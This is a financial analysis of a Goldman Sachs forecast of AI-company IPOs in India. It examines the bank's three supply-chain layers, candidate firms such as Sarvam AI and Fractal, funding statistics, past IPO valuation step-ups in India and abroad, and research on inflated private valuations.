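Goldman Sachs sorts its 84 Private AI Contenders into three layers by their place in the supply chain. Upstream companies supply what AI runs on, which IANS lists as power generation and transmission, semiconductor supply, chip design, quantum computing, data centres, cloud services and data management. Midstream companies build foundation models (large general-purpose AI models that other companies adapt) and the systems for training and running them. Downstream companies use AI in other industries, such as healthcare or defence.

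| Layer | Companies | Value today | Average value | Share of value today | Share of expected listings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 35 | $35 billion | $1 billion | 64% | 66% |
| Midstream | 7 | $2 billion | $290 million | 4% | 3% |
| Downstream | 42 | $18 billion | $430 million | 33% | 31% |
| All | 84 | $55 billion | $650 million | 100% | 100% |

The company counts, dollar values and shares of expected listings come from Free Press Journal, except for the count of 35 upstream companies, which is the total of 84 minus the companies in the other two layers. The averages and the shares of today's value are this report's calculations, and the shares do not add up exactly because of rounding.

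The youngest companies may explain the small differences between the last two columns. The 14 or so that the forecast leaves out are worth about $5 billion if the remaining pool is worth $50 billion. If $2 billion of that $5 billion is upstream, $2.5 billion downstream and $0.5 billion midstream, the remaining pool splits 66, 31 and 3 per cent, as in the bank's forecast (own calculation).

The 66 per cent is more likely to be a share of value than of the number of IPOs. IANS describes it as a share of value, while Free Press Journal writes only of a share of "potential AI-related listings", which could mean either. A share of value also fits the other numbers better. If the figure were a share of the number of IPOs, 12 to 23 of the 18 to 35 listings that the forecast implies would come from the 35 upstream companies and only 6 to 12 from the other 49 (own calculation). Upstream companies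 would then be nearly three times as likely to list as the rest, and because they are also larger, they would bring in well over 66 per cent of the value.

### Who might be on the list

The names of the 84 companies are not public, and press reports on the note describe only the types of company. The companies below fit the bank's descriptions, but Goldman Sachs may not have counted them.

Sarvam AI is the best-known candidate for the midstream layer. The company, founded in 2023 and based in Bengaluru, trains language models for Indian languages. Dina (2026), in *Sarvam is India's newest AI unicorn after a $234m round*, reported that it raised $234 million in June 2026 at a $1.5 billion valuation, including $150 million from HCLTech, a large Indian IT services company. VCCircle's *Sarvam AI joins unicorn club with $234 mn cheque from HCL Tech* (2026) describes the $234 million as the first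 instalment of a planned $300 million round.

Sarvam's sales are tiny compared with that valuation. Inc42's *Sarvam AI*, a company profile, puts its revenue for the year to March 2025 at about Rs 29.1 crore, or roughly $3 million. Investors valued the company at nearly 500 times that revenue (own calculation). The revenue figure is more than a year older than the valuation, and sales at such a young company may have grown several times over since then. But even if they had risen tenfold, the valuation would still be about 50 times revenue.

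Investors were paying mostly for what Sarvam might build. According to Business Today's *Sarvam AI becomes unicorn with $234 million funding* (2026), the company will spend the money on computing power and on training its next model, with a focus on coding, cybersecurity and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. In February it had launched two models, Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B, named for their 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. In late October, Das (2026) wrote in *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* that Sarvam plans to build a trillion-parameter model and open an office in San Francisco.

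In November Sarvam hired Sashikumar Sreedharan, a former head of Google Cloud in India, as president and chief business officer. Business Today's *Sarvam's next big bet* (2026) treats the appointment as a sign of changing priorities and says the bigger test will be turning research into a sustainable global business.

Much of the increase in Sarvam's value may already have happened. The $1.5 billion is seven times what the company was worth two years earlier, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI To Raise $250Mn from Nvidia, Accel & HCLTech* (2026). The Goldman Sachs forecast would quadruple the $1.5 billion to $6 billion, about 2,000 times Sarvam's revenue in the year to March 2025. If IPO buyers paid 20 times revenue, which is already a high price, Sarvam would need sales of $300 million a year to be worth that much. To reach that level by March 2031, its sales would have to more than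 double every year for six years (own calculation).

Sarvam is also too large for the forecast's assumptions to hold for the midstream layer. If Goldman Sachs counted it at $1.5 billion, it makes up three quarters of the layer's value, and the other six companies are worth about $80 million each. The bank's 3 per cent share implies that midstream listings will add $1.5 billion to $3 billion, which is an average of two very different outcomes. Sarvam alone would add $6 billion if it listed at 4x. If it stayed private, the other six would add only about $2 billion even if they all listed at 4x (own calculation).

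Other Indian model builders are much smaller. Das mentions Gnani AI, which trained its speech recognition on a decade of recordings from Indian call centres and raised $4.2 million in July 2026. A company raising that little is probably years from a large IPO.

#### Cloud and data centre companies

Krutrim used to compete with Sarvam in building language models. Rediff's *How Krutrim Became India's First AI Unicorn* (2026) reported that it has repositioned itself as an AI cloud provider, renting out computing power and the software to use it. This change would move Krutrim from midstream to upstream in Goldman Sachs's scheme. Krutrim made its first annual net profit in the year to March 2026.

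Goldman Sachs probably did not count both Krutrim and Sarvam in the midstream layer, whose seven companies it values at $2 billion in total. Krutrim, a unicorn, was worth at least $1 billion at some point, and adding Sarvam's $1.5 billion would exceed that total. The bank must have placed one of them in another layer, valued it well below its peak or left it out (own calculation).

NDTV's *Sarvam AI, Emergent Labs, Neysa And C2i* (2026) names two more companies that would fit upstream. Neysa runs an AI cloud, and C2i designs chips that manage the power supply inside data centres. Companies in this layer differ in how much capital they need early on. A cloud company has to buy expensive processors before it can earn anything from them, while a chip designer can start with a small team of engineers and pay another company to manufacture its product.

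Several of India's large data centre operators belong to companies that are already listed. Nxtra is a subsidiary of Bharti Airtel, and AdaniConneX is a joint venture between Adani Enterprises and the American operator EdgeConneX. Business Today named Adani Enterprises among the 42 listed AI enablers that Goldman Sachs picked out in September.

The IPO of a subsidiary can raise India's total market capitalisation without giving investors anything new, because anyone who owned shares in the listed parent already owned part of the subsidiary. Suppose a listed company is worth $10 billion, including $3 billion for a data centre business that it owns outright. It sells a fifth of that business to the public for $600 million. The parent is still worth about $10 billion, because it holds $600 million in cash and a stake worth $2.4 billion. But the data centre business now has its own market capitalisation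 of $3 billion, so the market's total rises to about $13 billion.

If the 84 companies include many subsidiaries like this, their listings could add the forecast amount to the market's total value while giving investors little they can't already buy. Goldman Sachs may well have left such subsidiaries out, since it describes the companies as recipients of private capital, but outsiders can't check this without the companies' names.

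#### Companies that apply AI

Emergent Labs sells a platform that builds software automatically, from the screens a user sees to the systems behind them. NDTV reported in February 2026 that the company had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue. Companies usually calculate this figure by multiplying the latest month's subscription income by 12, so it reflects the current pace of sales rather than the past year's revenue, and it can fall quickly if customers cancel. Still, $100 million is about 30 times Sarvam's revenue for the year to March 2025, which suggests some Indian AI companies can earn substantial sums without training their own large model.

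The layers also overlap. Emergent could count as downstream, because Free Press Journal lists enterprise software there, or as midstream, because it makes a tool for building other products.

Transline Technologies, which works in AI surveillance and biometric identification, is closer to an IPO. Business Today's *AI push puts tech companies in IPO spotlight* (2026) reported on its proposed listing two days after the first articles on the Goldman Sachs forecast, and placed it in an "emerging AI-linked IPO pipeline" with Fractal. Companies were selling cameras and fingerprint readers before the AI boom. AI can make these products more useful, for example by searching hours of video for one person, but most of the sale may still be equipment and installation.

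### How broad the definition is

The press reports give no minimum share of revenue that must come from AI. For upstream companies, the label seems to depend on whether AI needs the product. That test is broad, since AI needs a lot of electricity, but so do steelworks and air conditioners. Goldman Sachs's September list of AI enablers included Waaree Energies, which makes solar panels, and the bank may have used an equally broad test for private companies.

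A hypothetical power company worth $1 billion sells a tenth of its electricity to data centres, and AI makes up a third of what those data centres run. About 3 per cent of the company's sales therefore depend on AI. If such a test puts the company on the list, its full $1 billion counts as AI value. It would count for about $33 million if it were weighted by its share of AI sales.

There is a good case for including infrastructure anyway. Suppliers have often gained the most from a boom, and in India much of the AI spending goes to them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists a $17.5 billion investment by Microsoft in Indian AI infrastructure among the large commitments of 2025. That is more than four times the private investment the report counts in Indian AI companies that year. An investor who wants to profit from AI in India may do better with a maker of electrical transformers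 than with a company that builds AI models.

Other investors also count infrastructure as part of the AI industry. Gopal Jain, who heads the Indian private equity firm Gaja Capital and has backed both Fractal and Sarvam, calls AI a "five-layer cake" in Business Standard's *Gaja Capital's next bet is India's AI stack* (2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, has used the same image, with energy at the bottom, followed by chips, data centres, models and applications.

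Huang's version is more informative than Goldman Sachs's three layers, one of which combines energy, chips and data centres. A data centre built for AI would probably not exist without it, while a wind farm might sell all its electricity to households. The press reports give $35 billion for the combined layer and no separate figure for power, so anyone estimating the effect of leaving out power companies has to guess their share.

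The table shows how the forecast changes with the definition, using the bank's own shares of expected listings (own calculation).

| Companies that count as AI | Forecast |
|---|---|
| All three layers | $50–100 billion |
| All except power companies, if power is a quarter of upstream value | $42–84 billion |
| All except power companies, if power is half of upstream value | $34–67 billion |
| Midstream and downstream only | $17–34 billion |
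| Midstream only | $1.5–3 billion |

Counting only companies that build or apply AI would cut the forecast by two thirds. The same listings could still add $50 billion to $100 billion to the stock market, but most of that would come from companies that supply both the AI industry and other customers. Some of those companies would have gone public without an AI boom.

Even the $17 billion to $34 billion may be too high, because the downstream layer is also loosely defined. Free Press Journal describes the companies in it as "AI adopters" in fields including financial services and digital commerce. By 2026 nearly every online shop and lender used AI somewhere, for instance to recommend products or detect fraud. A lender that uses AI to assess borrowers still makes its money from interest and loses it when borrowers default, so investors are likely to value it mainly as a lender.

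The AI Index, by contrast, covers companies in AI and machine learning that have received more than $1.5 million in funding since 2013. Its categories include semiconductors, quantum computing, cloud computing and data management, all of which are also in Goldman Sachs's upstream layer. For electricity, it has no category for power generation or transmission, only "energy management", which attracted $4.6 billion worldwide in 2025, or 1.3 per cent of all private AI investment (own calculation).

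An IPO would give investors better information about how much of a company's business is AI. Indian law requires a prospectus to disclose all material facts and makes those responsible liable for misleading statements, including those about AI. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates the stock market, published a consultation paper in June 2025 on how brokers, funds and exchanges use AI. Neither the disclosure duty nor the paper sets a minimum share of revenue that must come from AI before a company may call itself an AI business. Investors would have to judge from the accounts, but a company that sells electricity or software to many kinds of customer may not report its AI sales separately.

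### What the funding figures show

To support its forecast, Goldman Sachs cited a threefold rise in private funding for Indian AI startups, to $5 billion in 2025. The AI Index, which uses data from the research company Quid, gives a similar figure of $4.09 billion for 2025, but Tracxn's total is far lower.

Rediff describes the $5 billion as investment in "AI startups", a term that fits Sarvam better than a power company. But nearly two thirds of the value of the 84 companies is in infrastructure. If the funding total leaves out most power and data centre deals, its growth may be a poor guide to infrastructure, the larger part of the forecast.

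The 84 companies have received nearly 40 per cent of private AI capital in India since 2025. That share is surprisingly low for such prominent companies, given that Tracxn found the ten largest rounds brought in 90 per cent of AI funding in the first nine months of 2026. Goldman Sachs's list may leave out some of the best-funded startups, or the bank may count many smaller deals that Tracxn does not classify as AI.

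AI's share of all private equity investment in India rose from 5 per cent in 2024 to 20 per cent in 2026, but a share can also rise when investors spend less on everything else. AI investment of $1.6 billion in 2024, at 5 per cent of the total, implies total private equity investment of $32 billion. If that total had stayed the same, AI investment would have to reach about $6.4 billion a year to make up 20 per cent. If AI investment had instead stayed at its 2025 level of $5 billion, the total would have had to fall to $25 billion (own calculation). The actual figures could lie anywhere between these two cases, and the less AI investment grew in 2026, the more of the rise in its share came from lower investment in everything else.

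#### India's rank in the AI Index

In the ranking that Goldman Sachs cited, India was sixth for private AI funding in 2025. The countries above it differ enormously in size.

| Country | Private AI investment in 2025 | Newly funded AI companies in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.88 billion | 1,953 |
| China | $12.41 billion | 161 |
| United Kingdom | $5.90 billion | 172 |
| France | $4.36 billion | 84 |
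| Canada | $4.28 billion | 79 |
| India | $4.09 billion | 108 |

American companies received 70 times as much investment as Indian ones, and India's share of the world total was about 1.2 per cent (own calculation). Chinese companies received three times as much as Indian ones, and the real gap is probably larger, because the index leaves out government-backed funds. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that such funds put $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

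India's exact position means little, because one more deal the size of Sarvam's $234 million round would have lifted it above Canada to fifth place, and $234 million less would have dropped it to seventh, behind Germany at $3.89 billion. India ranks fourth for newly funded companies, with a clearer lead over Germany (108 to 92), but that ranking counts each company equally, whether it raised $2 million or $200 million. Most of India's 108 are probably too young to list within the forecast period.

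Anysphere, an American startup that makes an AI coding tool, raised $2.3 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $29.3 billion, according to the index. That valuation is more than half the combined value of Goldman Sachs's 84 Indian contenders.

#### Less money for companies close to an IPO

Total funding for Indian startups fell while AI funding rose. Outlook Business, citing Tracxn, reported that startups raised $11.7 billion in the year to March 2026, 18 per cent less than the year before. Late-stage funding fell 38 per cent to $5.6 billion, while early-stage funding grew 33 per cent to $4.8 billion.

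This matters to the forecast because Goldman Sachs's pool consists of mid-to-late-stage companies. Late-stage investors normally set the last private price before an IPO. When they make fewer deals, more of the valuations in the pool are old, and a company that needs money may have to accept a lower valuation. The growth in early-stage funding mainly helps companies that could list after 2031.

Companies can also list because private money is scarce. India had 47 technology IPOs in the year to March 2026, up from 31 the year before, according to Outlook Business. Some may have listed because private investors had become more selective. If the same happened to AI companies, more of them would list than Goldman Sachs expects, but they would be less able to demand four times their private valuation.

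The drop covers startups of every kind, so late-stage AI companies may have done better than average. But there is little sign of that in the funding Tracxn reports for them. They raised $280 million in the first nine months of 2026, which is small compared with a pool of about 70 companies together worth $50 billion.

#### One company with 87 per cent of the money

Funding for AI in Indian languages is the clearest case of money going to very few companies. Das, reporting on another Tracxn study, wrote that such companies raised $399 million in 2026 and that Sarvam received $345 million of it, or 87 per cent, in two rounds. The others together raised $54 million in seven rounds, more than double the $23 million they had raised in nine rounds in 2025, so Sarvam did not simply take money from its rivals.

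The 87 per cent applies only to Indian-language AI, which is a small field. Sarvam's $345 million is still more than a fifth of the $1.6 billion that Tracxn counted for all Indian AI startups in the first nine months of 2026, assuming both rounds fell within that period (own calculation). Santosh Meena, head of research at the Indian brokerage Swastika Investmart, told Outlook Business that concentrating capital in a few elite AI companies was a risk for India.

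Goldman Sachs's forecast requires at least 18 IPOs, and total funding is a poor guide to how many companies will be ready to list. One company that raises $345 million adds as much to the total as ten that raise $34.5 million each, but it can produce at most one IPO.

Politics also helped Sarvam. Business Standard's *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share* (2026) linked the concentration of funding to growing concern about "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to run AI that no foreign government can cut off. Das reported that interest in sovereign models increased after the American government issued an export-control order on 12 June 2026 that affected Anthropic's models. News of Sarvam's $234 million round came three days later, so investors must have negotiated most of it before the order. The order therefore can't explain much of the $1.5 billion valuation, though it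 may have made later fundraising easier.

Concern about sovereignty could bring Sarvam government contracts and customers who want an Indian supplier. That concern could also fade if access to American models became more secure, or if Indian companies decided that models they can download freely and run on their own computers gave them enough independence. Private investors can wait several years to see whether the demand lasts. In an IPO, Sarvam would have to persuade buyers that it will, and its accounts for the year to March 2025 show only $3 million of sales.

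## Do companies list at four times their private value?

Few large Indian technology companies have listed at four times an earlier private valuation. Of eight well-known ones that went public between 2021 and 2025, two did. Together, the eight listed at about 1.4 times their combined private valuation from two to four years earlier (own calculation). Fractal, India's first large AI listing, went public below its last private valuation.

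It is unclear where Goldman Sachs got its 4x multiple. IANS and Free Press Journal give the number without a source, and the PTI report on Rediff describes the forecast as based on "a few assumptions about the way forward for these companies".

An analyst could take a multiple like 4x from past listings or calculate it from expected profits. Suppose a private company is worth $500 million and is expected to earn $50 million a year by the time it lists. If investors pay 40 times profit for similar listed companies, it would list at $2 billion, or 4x. If they pay only 25 times profit by then, it would list at $1.25 billion, or 2.5x. If Goldman Sachs calculated its 4x from expected profits, the figure depends on share prices in October 2026, after a year in which its listed AI enablers had risen sharply.

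### Fractal's IPO

Fractal, founded in 2000, sells AI and data analysis to large companies. National Herald's *India’s first pure-play AI firm lists at a discount* (2026) calls it India's first "pure-play" AI company to go public, meaning one whose whole business is AI.

In Fractal's last known private deal before its IPO, the private equity firm Apax Partners sold a stake of about 6 per cent to 22 institutional investors in July 2025. Inc42's *Fractal Analytics Bags $170 Mn Via Secondary Sale At $2.4 Bn Valuation* reported that the buyers paid $170 million and that a source expected the IPO to value Fractal at $3 billion. The $2.44 billion valuation is approximate, since 6 per cent of it would be $146 million, less than the buyers paid.

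Fractal's draft prospectus of August 2025 proposed an IPO of Rs 4,900 crore, but the company cut this to Rs 2,834 crore. The final price of Rs 900 a share valued Fractal at $1.7 billion, 30 per cent below the July valuation. In rupees the drop was about a quarter, because the rupee had weakened in between (own calculation).

| Date | Value of Fractal | Multiple of the July 2025 valuation |
|---|---|---|
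| January 2022, investment by the private equity firm TPG | just over $1 billion | 0.4x |
| July 2025, sale of Apax's stake | $2.44 billion | 1.0x |
| February 2026, IPO price (Rs 900) | $1.7 billion | 0.7x |
| 16 February 2026, first day's close on BSE (Rs 847.40) | $1.6 billion | 0.7x |
| Highest price since listing (Rs 1,118) | $2.0 billion | 0.8x |
| 23 November 2026 (Rs 821.85) | $1.5 billion | 0.6x |

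The multiples and the post-IPO dollar values are this report's calculations, based on share prices from The Week's *Fractal Analytics stock ends 7 pc lower in debut trade* (2026) and from *Fractal Analytics Ltd (FRAL)*, a page on the financial website Investing.com.

Existing owners of Fractal Analytics accepted the lower price. Investors bought 31.5 million shares in the IPO, of which only 11.4 million were new (Fractal Analytics, 2026). Existing shareholders sold the other 64 per cent (own calculation). Goldman Sachs was one of the four banks that managed the sale. Eight months later, it published a forecast that assumes companies list at an average of four times their private value.

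Moneycontrol's *देश की पहली सूचीबद्ध AI कंपनी* (2026) reported that Fractal's revenue in the quarter to September 2026 rose 19.8 per cent from a year earlier to Rs 956.5 crore, and that its profit more than doubled. The shares rose about 13 per cent on the news, but later that month they still traded below their IPO price.

Fractal would need a share price of about Rs 1,340 to be worth $2.44 billion again, more than the highest analyst target on Investing.com, Rs 1,280. Four times the July 2025 valuation would require about Rs 5,400 (own calculation).

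A Reuters report carried on *Fractal Analytics*, the stockbroker Zerodha's page about the company, linked the weak mood among IPO investors in 2026 to a sell-off in technology services stocks. Investors had reason to treat Fractal as a technology services company. Its own AI platform, Cogentiq, brings in only 4 per cent of revenue, according to Investing.com, and most of the rest comes from work for clients. Fractal is therefore a useful warning for companies in the downstream layer that sell services, but it is of little use for judging a chip designer or a data centre operator.

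### Eight other Indian technology IPOs

The table compares eight Indian companies' values at their IPO prices with their valuations in a private funding round about two to four years earlier. The private valuations are rounded figures from press reports at the time, and the step-ups are this report's calculations.

| Company | IPO | Earlier private valuation | Value at IPO price | Step-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
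| PB Fintech (insurance website Policybazaar) | November 2021 | $1 billion (mid-2018) | $5.9 billion | 5.9x |
| Zomato (food delivery) | July 2021 | $2 billion (late 2018) | $8.0 billion | 4.0x |
| Groww (stockbroking app) | November 2025 | $3 billion (October 2021) | $7.0 billion | 2.3x |
| Lenskart (glasses) | November 2025 | $4.5 billion (March 2023) | $7.9 billion | 1.8x |
| Paytm (payments) | November 2021 | $16 billion (November 2019) | $18.7 billion | 1.2x |
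| Meesho (online marketplace) | December 2025 | $4.9 billion (September 2021) | $5.6 billion | 1.1x |
| Swiggy (food delivery) | November 2024 | $10.7 billion (January 2022) | $10.3 billion | 1.0x |
| Ola Electric (electric scooters) | August 2024 | $5 billion (January 2022) | $4.0 billion | 0.8x |

Goldman Sachs's 4x is a weighted average, so the fairest comparison is with the companies' combined value, which rose 1.4x, from $47.1 billion to $67.4 billion. Using 1.4x instead of 4x would shrink the bank's forecast to about $18 billion to $36 billion. The simple average is 2.3x, raised by PB Fintech and Zomato, and the median is 1.5x (own calculation).

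Paytm and Swiggy lower the combined figure considerably. Each was already worth more than $10 billion, and it is harder for a company of that size to quadruple. The two companies that reached 4x started at $1 billion and $2 billion. This helps Goldman Sachs's case, since its mid-to-late-stage contenders are worth about $710 million on average.

But a low starting valuation doesn't guarantee a large increase. Fractal was worth just over $1 billion in January 2022, and four years later it listed at no more than 1.7 times that value. Small companies also tend to appear in tables like this one only if they grow. Few people would remember PB Fintech's 2018 valuation if it had stayed at $1 billion.

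The state of the market seems to have mattered at least as much as size. PB Fintech and Zomato raised money in 2018 and listed in 2021, when investors were paying unusually high prices for technology companies. The starting valuations of Groww, Meesho, Swiggy and Ola Electric date from that boom or its last weeks, and these companies listed in 2024 and 2025 at a combined 1.1 times those valuations (own calculation).

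Goldman Sachs's contenders may be more like the companies that raised money in the boom. According to the bank, private investment in Indian AI startups tripled in 2025, and valuations usually rise when investment does. But valuations set in 2024 or earlier may still be low.

### How the starting date changes the answer

The same IPO can look like a triumph or a disappointment, depending on which private valuation it is measured against.

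| Company | Step-up from an early valuation | Step-up from a later valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Zomato | 4.0x from late 2018 ($2 billion) | 1.5x from February 2021 ($5.4 billion) |
| Ola Electric | 4.0x from mid-2019 ($1 billion) | 0.7x from late 2023 ($5.4 billion) |
| Lenskart | 3.2x from July 2021 ($2.5 billion) | 1.6x from June 2024 ($5 billion) |
| Groww | 2.3x from October 2021 ($3 billion) | 1.0x from June 2025 ($7 billion) |
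| Fractal | 1.7x from January 2022 (just over $1 billion) | 0.7x from July 2025 ($2.44 billion) |

None of the five companies listed at even twice the later valuation. Funds that invest shortly before an IPO know roughly what the company could sell for, so they pay close to that price.

The early valuations are the better comparison for Goldman Sachs's forecast, because the bank starts from what the companies are worth now and gives them up to five years to list. Such a forecast for Ola Electric would have been right if made in 2019 but badly wrong if made in 2023.

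This also shows how Goldman Sachs could appear to be right when it isn't. Suppose one of the contenders is worth $500 million today, raises money at a $1.6 billion valuation in 2029 and lists at $2 billion in 2030. It would meet the 4x assumption, though investors in the 2029 round would gain only 25 per cent. But if the bank took the $500 million figure from a 2023 funding round and the company was already worth $1 billion by October 2026, the listing would still count as 4x even though the company's value had only doubled since the forecast.

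### AI companies that listed abroad

Investors abroad have been keener on AI companies than Indian investors were on Fractal. The next table covers six companies that listed in China, Hong Kong and the United States in 2025 and 2026. Zhipu, MiniMax and Anthropic build AI models, Moore Threads and MetaX design AI chips, and CoreWeave rents out computing power. The earlier valuations again come from press reports and company filings from the time, and the step-ups are our own calculations.

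| Company | IPO | Earlier private valuation | Value at IPO price | Step-up | First day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | New York, March 2025 | $19 billion (May 2024) | $19 billion | 1.0x | unchanged |
| Moore Threads | Shanghai, December 2025 | $4.2 billion (late 2024) | $7.6 billion | 1.8x | +425% |
| MetaX | Shanghai, December 2025 | $3.0 billion (early 2025) | $5.9 billion | 2.0x | +693% |
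| Zhipu | Hong Kong, January 2026 | $3.5 billion (2025) | $6.6 billion | 1.9x | +13% |
| MiniMax | Hong Kong, January 2026 | $4.2 billion (2025) | $6.5 billion | 1.5x | +109% |
| Anthropic | New York, November 2026 | $380 billion (February 2026) | $1.5–1.76 trillion | 4.0–4.6x | +17% |

At their IPO prices, the four Chinese companies were worth one and a half to two times their earlier valuations. That is well short of four times, but the increase took about a year or less. A company that doubles in value every year is worth four times as much after two years, the shortest period in Goldman Sachs's forecast.

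At the close of its first day of trading in Shanghai, Moore Threads was worth more than nine times its earlier private valuation, and MetaX more than fifteen times (own calculation). Such jumps partly reflect local conditions. Chinese regulators have long pressed companies to keep IPO prices low, and Moore Threads sold only about 15 per cent of its shares, so many buyers competed for few shares. American export controls also limit Chinese companies' access to Nvidia's best chips, which gives domestic chip designers customers they might not otherwise have, a protection that Indian designers lack.

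Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, is the only one of the six to have reached four times its private value at its IPO price. Investors valued it at $1.76 trillion when it went public, according to Hindustan Times' *Will Anthropic’s mega-valuation live up to the market’s faith?* (2026). Business Standard's *Anthropic pares IPO gains as shares slide 5% in after-hours trading* (2026) reported a 17 per cent gain on the first day. If the $1.76 trillion includes that gain, Anthropic's value at the IPO price was about $1.5 trillion (own calculation).

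Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and fell below the IPO price five days later, erasing the gain, according to *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times.

Expectations had also changed quickly before the IPO. Around the middle of the year, the Indian consulting firm Redseer (2026) wrote that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation "at or near the $1 trillion mark". Its value on listing was at most 1.8 times that target (own calculation).

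The American chip designer Cerebras is a similar case. Investors valued it at $8.1 billion in September 2025. Kotak Neo's *Goldman Predicts Record $160 Billion US IPO Wave In 2026* (2026) put its valuation at $23 billion after a later private round that raised $1 billion. Whatever the IPO price, the ratio of IPO valuation to private valuation is 2.8 times as large using the September 2025 figure as it is using the later one (own calculation).

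Anthropic also has far higher sales than any Indian model builder. Hindustan Times put its revenue at $81 billion a year, based on its recent pace of sales, so investors valued it at about 22 times revenue (own calculation). Sarvam's private investors valued it at nearly 500 times the revenue in its latest published accounts.

### What this means for data centres and power

Most of the value in Goldman Sachs's forecast comes from infrastructure, and the model builders are a poor guide to its value. A company can sell a trained model to many more customers without training it again, though it still has to pay for the computing power they use. A data centre operator usually needs about twice as many data centres to double its sales. Many Indian solar and wind companies sell their electricity under 25-year fixed-price contracts, so even a severe power shortage would barely increase the income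 from their existing plants.

CoreWeave is the closest match for India's data centre and AI cloud companies, and whether its IPO supports the fourfold figure depends on which funding round is used for comparison. It listed at about the same value as in its May 2024 round, even though its revenue rose from $229 million in 2023 to $1.9 billion in 2024. That value was more than nine times the roughly $2 billion at which investors valued it in April 2023.

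CoreWeave grew that fast by borrowing billions of dollars to buy Nvidia chips and renting them to a few large customers. Microsoft accounted for 62 per cent of its revenue in 2024. An Indian company could repeat this only if it found customers of similar size and lenders willing to finance the chips.

Infrastructure companies have a harder time listing at four times their private value because they need to raise money to build. For example, a hypothetical data centre company has shares worth $1 billion in total. For every $1 billion it spends on new buildings, it borrows $700 million and raises $300 million from shareholders, and the finished buildings are worth $1.3 billion. Each $1 billion of construction therefore adds $600 million to the value of its shares, but $300 million of that is cash the shareholders put in.

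To be worth $4 billion, this company has to spend $5 billion on construction, borrowing $3.5 billion and raising $1.5 billion from shareholders. Its market capitalisation would then be four times its old private valuation. But $1.5 billion of the $3 billion increase is money the new shareholders put in, so they and the original owners together would have gained only $1.5 billion.

If all the infrastructure companies that list grew this way, they would need to raise far more than the roughly $2 billion a year that the 84 contenders seem to raise now. At the low end of the forecast, infrastructure companies worth about $8 billion today would list at $33 billion. Half of that $25 billion increase would be new money from shareholders, and lenders would have to provide about $29 billion more (own calculation). This is possible, since Indian power companies routinely borrow large sums, but it would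 depend as much on interest rates as on enthusiasm for AI.

Equipment suppliers need less capital, and some have done very well on the Indian market. Netweb, the computer maker among the 42 listed enablers, sold shares at Rs 500 in its July 2023 IPO, and they traded above Rs 3,000 in late 2025. That sixfold gain came after the listing, so it doesn't count towards a step-up from private value.

### Why private valuations tend to be too high

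The special rights that funds negotiate can inflate a private valuation considerably. Suppose a fund buys a tenth of a company for $100 million, at a headline valuation of $1 billion, and negotiates the right to get its money back before anyone else. If a buyer later takes over the company for $300 million, the fund still gets its $100 million, and the other owners share $200 million. Without that right, the fund would get $30 million.

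Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev measured the effect in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020). They used legal filings to identify the rights attached to each class of share in 135 American unicorns. They then modeled what each class would receive if the company failed, was sold or went public, and how likely each outcome was. For each unicorn, they calculated the total value at which the newest shares were worth what the latest investors had paid.

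The headline valuations were 48 per cent above that value on average, and 14 were more than double it. By this measure, almost half the companies, 65 of the 135, were worth less than the $1 billion needed to count as unicorns.

If the Indian valuations were inflated by the same 48 per cent, a company would have to list at 5.9 times its true value to reach 4x on paper (own calculation). The difference shows up at an IPO, because the special shares normally become ordinary ones and everyone gets the same price. The American payments company Square sold shares to private investors at $15.46 in 2014 and went public at $9 a year later. Square had guaranteed those investors against a low IPO price, so it gave them extra shares. In Gornall and Strebulaev's study, 15 per cent of the unicorns had promised recent investors a minimum return in an IPO.

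The 48 per cent overstatement may not apply to India. The study covers American startups that had raised several rounds of venture capital, with different rights attached to the shares from each round. Goldman Sachs's list includes power and data centre companies, where investors often buy a controlling stake or ordinary shares. The overstatement is probably larger for startups like Sarvam than for these infrastructure companies.

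The step-ups of past IPOs are measured from headline valuations, so any overstatement in those valuations has already made the step-ups smaller. Subtracting it would count it twice. The overstatement may be one reason Swiggy and Meesho gained so little on paper.

### The companies that never list

A list of IPOs leaves out companies that failed before listing. Investors valued Byju's, an Indian online education company, at $22 billion in 2022, more than any of the eight companies in the table of Indian IPOs. It never listed, and a court opened insolvency proceedings against it in 2024. Adding Byju's to the eight at a final value of zero would cut their combined step-up from 1.4x to just under 1x (own calculation). PharmEasy, an online pharmacy valued at $5.6 billion in 2021, withdrew its IPO plans in 2022 and then raised money at a valuation about 90 per cent lower.

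The economist John Cochrane showed how much this can distort the returns on private companies in *The Risk and Return of Venture Capital* (2005). Researchers usually learn what a startup is worth only when it raises money, goes public or is sold, and all of these are more likely after it has done well. Cochrane corrected for this with a statistical model that estimated returns together with the chance of observing them, which cut the estimated average return from 698 per cent to 59 per cent.

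This weakens Goldman Sachs's forecast less than it may seem to. The bank applies the 4x only to companies that list, so it is fair to compare them with other companies that listed. It assumes that half to three quarters of the pool stays private and adds nothing to the market.

The problem is combining the two assumptions. If half the pool lists at four times its private value, those companies will be worth twice what the whole pool is worth today, even if every other company fails. If only a quarter lists at that multiple, it will be worth as much as the whole pool is now. The low end of the forecast depends on a few big winners, as is common in venture capital, but the high end requires big winners to be the norm among half of mid-to-late-stage companies.

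Redseer reviewed about 1,400 Indian companies and judged about 210 of them, or 15 per cent, ready to list within 24 months, according to Kotak Neo's *India's New-Age Listed Companies To Hit $1 Trillion Market Cap By 2030*. A higher share of Goldman Sachs's 70 companies should list, because they have already passed a first selection and have up to five years to do so.

### What happens to the shares afterwards

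A high price on the first day often doesn't last. In *The Long-Run Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (1991), Jay Ritter, an American finance professor, compared 1,526 American IPOs from 1975 to 1984 with similar companies that were already listed. Investors who bought the new shares at the end of the first day gained about 34 per cent over three years, compared with about 62 per cent for the similar companies. Ritter's explanation was that investors are periodically too optimistic about young growth companies, and that many companies go public at those times.

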